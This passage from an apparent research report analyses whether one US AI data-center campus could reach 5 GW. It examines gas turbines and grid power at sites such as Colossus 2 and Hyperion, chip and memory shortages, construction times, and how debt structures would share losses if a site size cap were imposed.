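The 7.6 GW of heavy turbines would take about two thirds of GE Vernova's annual output at its pace in the second quarter of 2026, or about a third at the 24 GW a year it planned for 2028. One site could buy that many, but ten such sites would need several years of GE Vernova's production, even if the company sold turbines to no one else.

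SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, has come close to ordering on this scale. Its contract with GE Vernova covers just under 8 GW of electricity demand at a combined power plant and data center in Ohio. With overhead of 20 to 40 percent, that would support about 5.7 to 6.7 GW of IT power. GE Vernova had received over half the contract's cash value by December, before delivering anything, and expects deliveries to pick up in 2028 and 2029. But in November, SoftBank recorded a $3.7 billion charge after revising its equipment purchases for several data center projects, including the one in Ohio, according to Reuters. So although the contract is good evidence that a company can reserve enough equipment for more than 5 GW, it's weak evidence that the site will reach that size.

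### Colossus 2 and its turbines across the state line

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, learned to start a site on gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, which it reportedly built in 122 days. The local utility couldn't supply the whole site that quickly, so the company brought in turbines on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs in spring 2025, when the company had no air permit for any of them. That July, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 MW.

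For Colossus 2, the company bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis, and began installing turbines there. Mississippi's regulators treated trailer-mounted turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without an air permit. Meanwhile, the company applied to run 41 permanent turbines with a total capacity of about 1,200 MW.

Opponents say the federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before such turbines start up, however they're mounted. In February 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue over 27 turbines in Southaven. In March the state's permit board approved the 41 permanent turbines. A few months earlier, Epoch AI had mentioned the company's turbines as a possible example of a developer getting around permit delays.

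The legal dispute has not visibly slowed Colossus 2, which reached 946 MW in under 16 months. Outsiders cannot tell whether the site would have grown faster without the dispute. By comparison, the study alone would take 12 months under PJM's proposed process.

The 41 turbines alone may not be enough for the site's present size. With 40 percent overhead, the site needs about 1,740 MW to supply 1,246 MW of IT power. Average consumption would be lower, at roughly 1,050 to 1,400 MW, but the site would have no spare turbines to cover repairs. Batteries can cover short peaks, but SpaceXAI would need the grid or more turbines for anything longer.

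The same method would be harder to use at 5 GW. The Southaven turbines average 29 MW, so a site with Colossus 2's overhead would need about 240 of them, not counting spares. A regulator might accept a few dozen trailer-mounted turbines as temporary equipment, but 240 would be hard to present that way because together they would be one of the largest power stations in the country.

### Hyperion and its dedicated power plants

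Meta chose grid power for Hyperion, its campus in northeastern Louisiana. In late 2024, the utility Entergy asked the state's regulator to approve three combined-cycle gas plants totaling 2,262 MW, largely to serve Meta. The regulator agreed in August 2025. Entergy planned to open two of the plants near the campus in late 2028 and the third, in another part of the state, in 2029. The project also included new high-voltage lines and substations.

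The three plants' capacity fits the campus well. The campus is forecast to need 1,676 MW of IT power in January 2028, or about 2,010 MW of facility power with 20 percent overhead. If one plant failed, the other two could produce only about 1,510 MW, but the rest of Entergy's grid could make up the difference. Hyperion therefore doesn't need its own spare turbines, a major advantage over an isolated site.

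The timing fits less well, because if Meta keeps to that forecast, Hyperion will reach about 1.7 GW most of a year before the first dedicated plant opens. Until then, it would need power from Entergy's other plants or temporary generators, or it would have to start more slowly. The grid route takes about four years from the application to the first new plant, compared with 16 months for the first 946 MW at Colossus 2.

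Meta is taking the grid route to a much larger campus, Hyperion. It designed the site for 5 GW, with a first phase of 2 GW by 2030, according to Quartz. In 2026, Meta and Entergy agreed on seven more gas plants, which would bring the project's total generating capacity to about 7.5 GW. An isolated 5 GW site would need about the same amount, 7.6 GW including spares. Meta and Entergy still have to build most of this capacity, but the project has a site, and a utility and a customer willing to commit to it.

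### Is power the binding constraint?

The Next Web's *AI’s power crunch is sending data-centre builders to the banks* repeats the common claim that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on AI. Epoch AI is less worried, and describes the 20 to 30 GW that American AI data centers may need by late 2027 as a large but manageable share of the country's power (30 GW is about 5 percent of US generation).

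Both can be right, because "constraint" can mean extra cost, a delay or a hard limit. The extra cost is bearable, since even if the gas plant for a 1 GW campus cost twice Bye's figure, the total bill would rise by only about a tenth. The delays are more serious, as the queues for lines, transformers and turbines show, but a company with money and a tolerant regulator can shorten them. Owners can build their own plants. OpenAI's Abilene campus, for example, started with gas generation on site and planned to add a grid connection later. Owners can also offer to cut consumption for the 1 to 5 percent of the year when the grid is under most strain, which Epoch AI notes can give them access to power they couldn't otherwise get.

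So far the record supports Epoch AI's view. Colossus 2 grew fivefold in little more than a year, during what the trade press called a power crunch. Power shortages could partly explain the slower growth that Epoch AI forecasts for 2028, but late construction would look the same in the data.

Developers who avoid the wait for a grid connection have to wait for turbines instead, and they compete for a limited supply. This restrains the industry's total capacity much more than the size of the largest site, because that site needs only one buyer who is early or rich enough to get ahead of the others. A national shortage could even push the biggest companies to concentrate their equipment where they already have permits and a grid connection.

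### Limits on one place

A 6 GW load is only about 1 percent of the roughly 500 GW that the United States generates on average, but it is large for a regional grid. PJM, which serves tens of millions of people, expects data centers to add 30 GW to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030, and a single 5 GW campus would account for a sixth of that. Four local limits matter more for such a site than the national total.

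**Gas supply.** A 6 GW plant burns roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion cubic feet of gas a day at full power, depending on its efficiency. That is around 1 percent of American production but about half of what a large interstate pipeline carries. A campus near several pipelines could get this much gas from them, but most other sites would need a new pipeline. Makholm and Olive consider the competitive pipeline system one of the developers' main advantages, and it helps explain why so many of the largest projects are in the South and the Midwest.

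**Air permits.** American law imposes major permitting requirements on facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Even with modern exhaust catalysts, a 6 GW combined-cycle plant would emit on the order of 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Cleaner turbines would not bring it under the threshold, and regulators might refuse the permit in a region that already has poor air. Fuel cells would avoid most of these emissions, but the site would need about 20,000 modules.

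**Construction.** Few companies have built gas plants of this size. The 3.6 GW West County Energy Center in Florida took five years from permit to completion, and Bye found only one other American gas plant of similar size from the past 25 years. Before the first gigawatt AI site existed, she concluded that the United States might have one 5 GW site by 2030 but almost certainly no more than three. That still looks reasonable, although the orders for Ohio and Louisiana make a first 5 GW site somewhat more likely.

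**Grid stability.** Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. If a voltage dip makes a large data center switch to its backup supply, the grid suddenly has too much generation. The grid operator PJM has proposed rules on how large computing sites must behave during such disturbances, citing an incident on 22 July 2026. ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, has said it can safely absorb a sudden loss of load of up to about 2.6 GW, which is about half the demand of a 5 GW campus.

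An owner could divide a campus into sections that disconnect separately, spread the load over several campuses or leave the grid. An isolated campus would not endanger anyone else's supply, but it would need its four spare turbines and enough pipeline capacity for its full demand. It also could not draw power from the grid when something went wrong.

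## Do chips, memory or construction time limit one site?

At Colossus 2's ratio of about 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, a campus with 5 GW of IT power would hold about 6 million H100e, four times as much as the largest site today. AI chip factories are short of capacity at several steps, and one large memory maker expects its shortage to last until 2030. Whether these shortages limit the largest site depends on who gets the available chips.

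### From a wafer to a working rack

An AI chip starts on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A factory prints many copies of a processor on the wafer, then cuts it into bare processors called dies. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chipmaking of this kind.

Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data much faster than ordinary memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC or a subcontractor then mounts the dies and the memory stacks close together on a shared base. TSMC calls its version CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Epoch AI estimates that the dies are ready about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before.

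After delivery, the owner must install and connect the racks. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that this took about three months, and by the end of that year it took only weeks. The largest cloud companies got the first racks of Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, running in about a month, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A die can therefore be at work in a data center five to seven months later, if every supplier along the way has spare capacity.

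### Where the chain is tight

In 2025 the shortage was in packaging and memory. Epoch AI calculated that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, but only about 12 percent of the world's advanced dies. They could outbid phone makers for more dies, but they couldn't get much more packaging or HBM that way because they were already using almost all of it.

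Dies became scarce in 2026 because all the main AI chip families were moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. TSMC can't raise output quickly because it has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where the machines stand. It is building another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, but production there won't start until the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*. 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限* reports that in October 2026 TSMC's chairman still described the gap between supply and demand as large.

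Chip-packaging capacity is growing. TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. The market research firm TrendForce cites an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 for 2026 and expects the severe shortage to start easing by 2027.

Memory looks like the tightest limit. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung has already allocated all the HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that it will make in 2027, and that it expects the shortage to deepen that year and continue in 2028. The article puts demand for HBM at about twice the supply. SK Hynix has signed contracts with 14 large customers for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Counting orders still under negotiation, it considers its memory practically sold out until 2029, according to Clubic's *Mauvaise nouvelle : la crise de la RAM va durer*.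 Memory is short partly because HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and HBM4 takes nearly four times as much. New AI chips also carry more HBM.

Memory makers' forecasts of a shortage deserve some suspicion, because talk of shortage helps them when they negotiate prices. But Nvidia is acting as if it believes the forecasts. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly because of multiyear memory purchases.

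Chiam and colleagues calculate that redirecting a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, enough for a campus of at least a gigawatt. Those chips would still need memory and packaging.

### One site's share of world output

These shortages limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year, but buyers decide how many go to one site. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, spread over many data centers. With enough power at one location, the same chips would have filled a campus larger than any that exists today. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites some outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026.

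Epoch AI's sales estimates help show how much of the world's chip supply one site would need. They total 2.7, 3.0 and 3.9 million H100e for the first three quarters of 2025. The cumulative total then rose from about 16 million to about 20 million by the end of the year, which implies roughly 4 million in the fourth quarter and about 13.5 million for all of 2025. Epoch AI suggests growth of two to three times for 2026. If that applies to yearly output, the world would make 27 to 40 million H100e that year.

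| Year and assumption | World output | Share for a 2 GW site | Share for a 5 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.5 million H100e | 18% | 44% |
| 2026, output doubles | 27 million H100e | 9% | 22% |
| 2026, output triples | 40 million H100e | 6% | 15% |

Nvidia's sales provide a rough check. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, that would equip 3.6 GW in a quarter, or about 14 GW in a year. Nvidia's chips make up a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so total output would be around 23 GW a year. A 5 GW site would take 22 percent of that, or more if newer hardware costs more per gigawatt than Epoch AI's figure, which dates from 2025.

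A single site is unlikely to receive more than about a quarter of the AI chips made in a year. Google owns more AI computing capacity than any other company, about a quarter of the world total, and spreads it over many sites. Meta owns about a tenth. For one site to need more than a quarter of a year's output, a buyer of Google's size would have to send every new chip there. By that standard, a 5 GW site was out of reach with 2025 production. With 2026 production it is just about possible, and the limit for a site filled within one year would be between 6 and 9 GW.

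Companies fill large campuses over several years, which makes it much easier to supply the chips. At the 2026 production rate, a 5 GW site filled over three years would need 5 to 7 percent of chip output each year. All the chips at Colossus 2 equal 4 to 5 percent of one year's output at that rate.

These shares assume chips like those at Colossus 2. With the more efficient mix of chips that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, a 5 GW campus would hold 11.5 million H100e. If memory shortages kept world output at 27 million H100e a year, the campus would need 43 percent of a year's production, and even a very rich owner would need two or three years to fill it. If output doubled again to 54 million, the share would be 21 percent. Chip supply could delay a 5 GW site if production stopped growing, but memory makers forecast only that demand will exceed supply, not that supply will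 stop growing.

The chip shortage affects smaller buyers first. Chiam and colleagues asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster of chips and found that other customers had already taken them all. A company able to build a 5 GW campus could use multiyear contracts to reserve its chips long before the buildings were ready.

### How long a gigawatt takes to build

In November 2025, Epoch AI found that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power, though most of these times were still forecasts. Five sites were due to reach one gigawatt in 2026, and the table shows their progress as of late November. The estimates in the last column are IT power plus 20 to 40 percent.

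| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW of facility power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | by June 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | March 2026 | 760–890 MW in late November |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 810–950 MW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | about 1,150 MW in late November |

Three of the five reached that point within the year. Revised estimates, rather than late building, may explain part of the shortfall at the other two, since Epoch AI had called the Atlanta site borderline from the start. Colossus 2 had the shortest planned construction time in the range, at 12 months, but took about 16, which is still very fast.

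These measurements start when satellite images or permits show that builders have begun to clear the land. They leave out the search for a site and the negotiations over power, which can take years. The end date is approximate because the rule of thumb about finished roofs allows 150 days by default, according to Epoch AI, and because a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when new evidence first puts it above 1 GW.

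Electrical equipment can take longer to arrive than a site takes to build. The average wait for a large transformer is 128 weeks, almost twice as long as Colossus 2 took to pass a gigawatt. A company that wants to build that fast on grid power has to either order transformers before it has a site or buy them from someone else.

Labor needs are harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that everything except the computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including construction labor. If 10 to 20 percent of this pays for workers on site, at $150,000 each a year, a 5 GW campus built over four years would need roughly 12,000 to 23,000 workers at any one time. Few rural areas have that many builders and electricians, so the owner would have to bring most of them in and house them. Higher wages can attract workers from other projects, but several such campuses at once would compete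 for the same people.

### Do larger projects slow growth down?

Epoch AI has argued that chips and construction time do limit a single site, in an essay written when Colossus 1 was still the largest AI supercomputer its staff knew of. Because nobody knows in advance how much money a far larger AI system will earn, investors prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold each time, and to see the returns before paying for the next step. Each step also takes longer than the one before. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center for a few billion dollars takes one to two years, and building a very large data center with its power plant takes two to three years. Beyond that, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

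The essay's best guess is that lead time, from planning a project to putting a new model into use, grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing capacity. OpenAI's stock of computing equipment was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, and at that rate a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites fit the rule surprisingly well. Colossus 2 had roughly 1.1 million H100e after 16 months of construction, about eleven times what Colossus 1 had after 122 days. The extra construction time was about a year. But two projects by one unusually fast company are weak evidence, and the rule covers planning as well as construction, while these times cover only construction.

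Other sites have moved faster than the essay expected. The essay expected Meta's Hyperion to exceed 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but the latest forecast has it reaching about 1.6 GW in January 2028. Abilene's builder aimed for 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after work began, and nearly met that target.

The argument's weaker claim is that investors must wait until a project is finished to learn whether it is profitable. Companies open large campuses in stages. SpaceXAI could start using the first chips at Colossus 2 after eight months, while construction continued next door, and it has since rented part of the site to Anthropic. Once an owner sees customers paying for the first building, it has much less reason to hesitate over later ones.

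Growth hadn't slowed by the end of 2025 either. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold that year, according to Epoch AI, and capacity at the record site was still on its trend in November 2026. The slowdown in power growth forecast for 2028 would fit the lead-time argument, but grid delays could also explain it. Lead times probably lengthen with size, but by less than the essay assumed. The essay itself says the effect could be half as large as it estimates.

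Even the full effect would leave room for a 5 GW site by 2030. The site's 6 GW of facility power is six times the one-gigawatt mark, so the rule adds

log<sub>10</sub> 6 ≈ 0.8 years

to the time for the first gigawatt. With Colossus 2's 16 months as the fast end and 3.6 years as the slow end, the total comes to between 2.1 and 4.4 years. A slow builder who wanted 5 GW running at the end of 2030 had to break ground by August 2026, as Meta did at Hyperion. A builder as fast as SpaceXAI could wait until the autumn of 2028, if it had already secured the chips, the transformers and the power.

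## Who pays for a gigawatt campus, and who loses if it is cut back?

Based on Epoch AI's November 2025 figures, a 5 GW campus would cost $220 billion. Each gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else.

Newer estimates differ partly because they use different units. 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reports that the investment research firm Bernstein puts the cost at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt. Data centers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips are at the top of that range, and those with OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, are at the bottom. In June, Bernstein based its estimate on the whole data center's electricity use and assumed that the racks would use 78 percent of it. If these October figures rest on the same assumption, they equal $44 billion to $51 billion per gigawatt at the racks, so Epoch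 AI's figure still looks reasonable.

These estimates can change quickly. Bernstein's June figure for Vera Rubin was $47.3 billion, but the firm has since cut its expected price for one rack from $9.1 million to $7.5 million after revising its assumptions about memory and storage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June that a gigawatt cost $50 billion to $60 billion and would soon cost $80 billion to $100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026). By October his figure was $50 billion, including land and power, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Nvidia sells the most expensive part of the campus, so it has an interest in making such sums sound normal.

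Epoch AI estimates in a newer model that a gigawatt of capacity costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, spread over the life of the equipment. The cost rises to about $13 billion a year if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if they stay useful for seven. Electricity makes up about $0.6 billion of the annual cost at the model's prices and usage, so an owner who switches off a gigawatt of chips saves only a small share of the total.

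### Four ways to pay

The simplest way to pay for a campus is for a company to use its own cash and issue bonds that the whole company owes. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes this as the traditional model for large cloud companies. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to cost over $100 billion when complete. If Microsoft pays for Fairwater this way, its other businesses can still repay the bondholders if the campus earns less than expected. But in June, Epoch AI found that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which gives even very rich companies a reason to seek outside funding.

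Meta raised outside money for its Hyperion campus by selling 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 through a network of special purpose vehicles (SPVs). An SPV is a company created for one project, which borrows money, owns the asset and repays its lenders from the rent. The whole investment is about $30 billion for 2 GW, or $15 billion per gigawatt. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except hardware, so the deal evidently doesn't pay for the chips.

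Lenders wanted about twenty years of predictable rent, but Meta wanted to be able to leave, so they settled on five successive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049. At each renewal date Meta can give up part or all of the campus, which then goes up for sale. If the sale raises less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference, a promise called a residual value guarantee. The debt pays 6.58 percent interest. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks that is at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on ordinary bonds, which comes to over $5 billion in extra interest. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. The credit rating agency Moody's counts about $970 billion of lease commitments at the largest cloud companies, of which $660 billion doesn't appear on their balance sheets.

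A developer can also borrow against a lease with another company. Blue Owl's Stack Infrastructure is building Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico, and Oracle has agreed to rent it. About 20 banks have lent $18 billion for construction. The project could cost as much as $165 billion in total, according to ABC Money's *Oracle force majeure notice rattles $165bn data centre plan* (2026).

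Lenders to such a project depend on the tenant paying on time. The gas pipeline for Jupiter's power plant is about six months late, and in September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which lets a party suspend some obligations because of events outside its control. The notice could delay Oracle's rent payments for three years without ending the lease or putting anyone in default, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. Oracle says the project is on schedule. If the rent came late, interest would keep accruing. At a 7 percent rate, that would be about $1.3 billion a year on the full $18 billion.

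### The $34.5 billion chip lease

The fourth structure finances the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes an SPV, AI XPV Platform, that is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders, led by the investment firm Apollo, pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend much against equipment that hasn't arrived.

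The debt has three layers, called tranches, with different claims on the rent and the chips:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Place in the queue | Broadcom's backstop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Before B | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, provides a backstop, a promise to cover part of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stops paying. After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom pays what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Any proceeds left over go to the B lenders. Their interest rate is 2.75 percentage points higher than the A2 lenders' rate, partly because the backstop doesn't cover them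 and partly because they are repaid later.

Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to construct buildings for the chips, with 1.43 GW of capacity, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Fluidstack, a company that rents out computing capacity, will lease the buildings and provide the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, one of the projects, Lake Mariner in New York State, pays 7.75 percent on its debt. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

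A later deal leaves lenders with more of the risk. In October 2026, banks and Blackstone agreed to finance another $63 billion of equipment for Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt, Broadcom will pay the difference, up to about $43 billion. The lenders therefore bear the first part of any loss, up to 27.5 percent of the debt.

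Anthropic may also end up borrowing its chip rent from Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can pay the rent by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, and that the interest compounds instead of being due in cash. Anthropic could therefore keep paying its lessors for a while after running short of its own money, but Broadcom would have more to lose if Anthropic then failed.

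### Is there enough money?

Epoch AI argued in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. Anthropic had under $9 billion of annualized revenue when it announced its building programme in November 2025, yet the programme attracted nearly $50 billion of debt. Lenders accepted future rent as security because suppliers richer than Anthropic backed much of that rent. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, which should make larger deals easier. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone described the chip lease as the start of a platform for more than 20 GW through 2028.

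Borrowing became harder in the autumn. More than 30 bankers, fund managers and others told Bloomberg, for *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, that raising money had become significantly more difficult within months. The yield on the highest-rated data center bonds had risen from below 5 percent at the start of 2026 to nearly 7 percent. At least 18 riskier financings carried yields above 10 percent. A large European bank was close to its lending limit for the sector, and some insurers had reached theirs months earlier.

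Lenders have become much more particular about the tenant. CoreWeave, which owes about $50 billion, is the only tenant behind seven of the 20 project bonds in a Morgan Stanley survey. Its own bonds were yielding 14 to 16 percent by October. According to 董's *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？*, bonds backed by CoreWeave's rent paid an average of about 4 percentage points more than safe government debt in late September, before the worst of the fall in bond prices. Those backed by Fluidstack's rent with Google's support averaged about 2 points more, and those with Amazon as tenant averaged 1.5 points more.

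Even the strongest companies now pay more for credit. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* reports record prices for insurance against a default by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta or Nvidia, though they remain far below Oracle's $2.88 a year per $100 of debt. Some investors are also rejecting deals. Carlyle, a large investment firm, has turned down several, and one hedge fund rejected a project because the customer could leave if the project ran more than three months late. Direct lending by private funds fell 28 percent in the third quarter from a year earlier, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, although that figure covers all industries.

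Epoch AI's argument predates most of this, but it has held up for the biggest borrowers. Banks and Blackstone committed to the $63 billion chip deal on 26 October, less than two weeks after CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed prices. A 5 GW campus built over four years would need about $55 billion a year, less than that deal. Paying two more percentage points of interest on the campus's full $220 billion cost would add about $4.4 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of the annual cost. An owner who expected the campus to be profitable would probably accept that. Tight credit, like a shortage of chips, constrains small companies long before it stops the largest site.

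The biggest deals are vulnerable because they rely on a few guarantors and on very fast growth at a few tenants. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on data centers through 2045 and had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time. If revenue stopped growing, lenders could refuse new projects within weeks, whereas a shortage of turbines builds up over years.

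### Half of a 2 GW campus

Suppose a developer plans a campus with 2 GW of IT power and governments then limit every site to 1 GW. At Epoch AI's prices, the buildings and power equipment cost $28 billion and the hardware $60 billion. One SPV owns the buildings and power equipment, funded by $3 billion from the developer, $3 billion of junior debt and $22 billion of senior debt. Another owns the hardware, funded by $8 billion of junior debt and $52 billion of senior debt, roughly the same split as in Anthropic's lease. A single AI company rents everything, and a richer supplier guarantees all the senior debt. These sums are illustrative, but the proportions resemble those of real deals.

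The worst time for the cap to take effect is the day the whole campus opens, because the SPVs have then borrowed the full amount and repaid none of it. As long as the tenant has to keep paying, it bears the loss alone and owes roughly $8 billion a year for a gigawatt it can't use. It could lose more than that in sales, since Huang claims a gigawatt can earn $40 billion a year. The tenant could recover a good part of the loss by moving the idle chips to a smaller site, which the cap would allow.

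Now suppose the tenant stops paying for the unused half, either because it has gone bankrupt or because its contract allows it. The owners of the idle equipment have to sell it. Suppose that the buildings and power equipment fetch 30 percent of their cost, mainly because transformers and turbines are scarce, and that the chips fetch 60 percent. The second gigawatt then raises about $4 billion from buildings that cost $14 billion and $18 billion from hardware that cost $30 billion, a total loss of $22 billion. If the tenant keeps renting the first gigawatt as before, the loss falls in this order:

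1. The developer loses its whole $3 billion.
2. The junior lenders lose all $11 billion they lent to the two SPVs.
3. The backstop provider pays the remaining $8 billion, which is still owed to the senior lenders.
4. The senior lenders lose nothing unless the backstop provider can't pay or its promise has a lower ceiling.

If many campuses had to sell their chips at once and recovered only 30 percent of the cost, the backstop provider would owe $17 billion instead of $8 billion. Broadcom supports both of the large Anthropic leases, so a sudden cap could expose it to several claims at the same time.

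Who bears the loss also depends on the legal structure. In the example, rent from the surviving gigawatt helps to repay the debt on the idle one. If each building and its chips belonged to a separate SPV, the investors in the surviving gigawatt would lose nothing, and the backstop provider's share of the $22 billion would rise from $8 billion to $15 billion. Broadcom's newer formula shifts some of this back to the lenders. Applied to the $30 billion of idle hardware, it would cost the lenders $8.25 billion and Broadcom $3.75 billion.

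### The utility and the county

A utility may have built power plants for the campus. With 20 percent overhead, the gigawatt that was cut would have needed 1.2 GW of generation. Building that much in combined-cycle gas plants costs $2.4 billion to $3 billion at late-2025 prices. The utility loses that money only if it can't sell the electricity to anyone else and its contract doesn't make the campus pay. Where power is short, it should be able to find other buyers. Otherwise it will probably ask regulators to let it charge its remaining customers.

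Transmission lines and substations built for one remote site are harder to reuse. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, which would protect the utility from that part of the loss. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that the company is still deciding how to handle capacity it leases in existing data centers.

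Local government loses future tax revenue, though less than the price of the campus suggests. Epoch AI's cost model assumes no sales tax, because most states exempt data center equipment. Many large sites also get property tax reductions. A county that has waived most of its taxes for the first ten years loses little during that time if half the campus closes. It would lose more if it had already paid for roads or water pipes, expecting later revenue.

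### When the limit comes

The table shows the loss on the second gigawatt for different dates, leaving out the utility and the county.

| When the limit arrives | Loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | about $0.7 billion | Developer |
| Midway, with half the money for the second gigawatt's buildings spent | about $5 billion | Developer $3 billion, junior lenders $2 billion |
| Opening day, tenant stops paying for the idle half | about $22 billion | Developer $3 billion, junior lenders $11 billion, backstop provider $8 billion |
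| Opening day, tenant keeps paying | about $8 billion a year | Tenant |

Before construction, the developer has paid for designs, permits and deposits, here assumed to total 5 percent of the cost of the second gigawatt's buildings. Real losses could be higher, as SoftBank's $3.7 billion charge for revised equipment orders suggests. Lenders can take back money the SPV hasn't spent. The tenant probably owes nothing, because leases like these usually start only when the owner delivers the capacity. Anthropic's cloud contracts are similar. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it.

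If the limit comes midway through construction, the developer has spent $7 billion on buildings for the second gigawatt and can recover about $2 billion. Much less money is at stake than on opening day because the chips haven't arrived, but the lenders have less protection. At Lake Mariner, Google's backstop for each lease takes effect only when that lease begins, so it doesn't cover unfinished buildings. If the second gigawatt's buildings were 90 percent complete when the limit came, the loss would be nearly $9 billion. The developer and the junior lenders would lose all their money, and the senior lenders would lose almost $3 billion, with no guarantor to repay them.

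The hardware loss shrinks again after a site opens. If the tenant repays the chip debt evenly over a five-year lease, $12 billion of the second gigawatt's $30 billion would still be owed after three years. A cap that let operating sites run for another five years would therefore avoid most of the loss on chips, but there would still be debt on the buildings, which at Hyperion runs until 2049. Guarantors and junior lenders would have the most reason to lobby against a sudden cap.

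### Could a company leave because the law changed?

The tenant's right to stop paying makes the biggest difference in the example. Public accounts of these contracts by Epoch AI, Van Nieuwerburgh and Bloomberg mention no right to end a lease because a new law has limited the site's size. The exits they describe are for other reasons. Lawyers told Bloomberg about deals in which customers can leave after a delay of 180 days or more, and Meta can leave Hyperion at the end of each four-year lease if it honours its guarantee.

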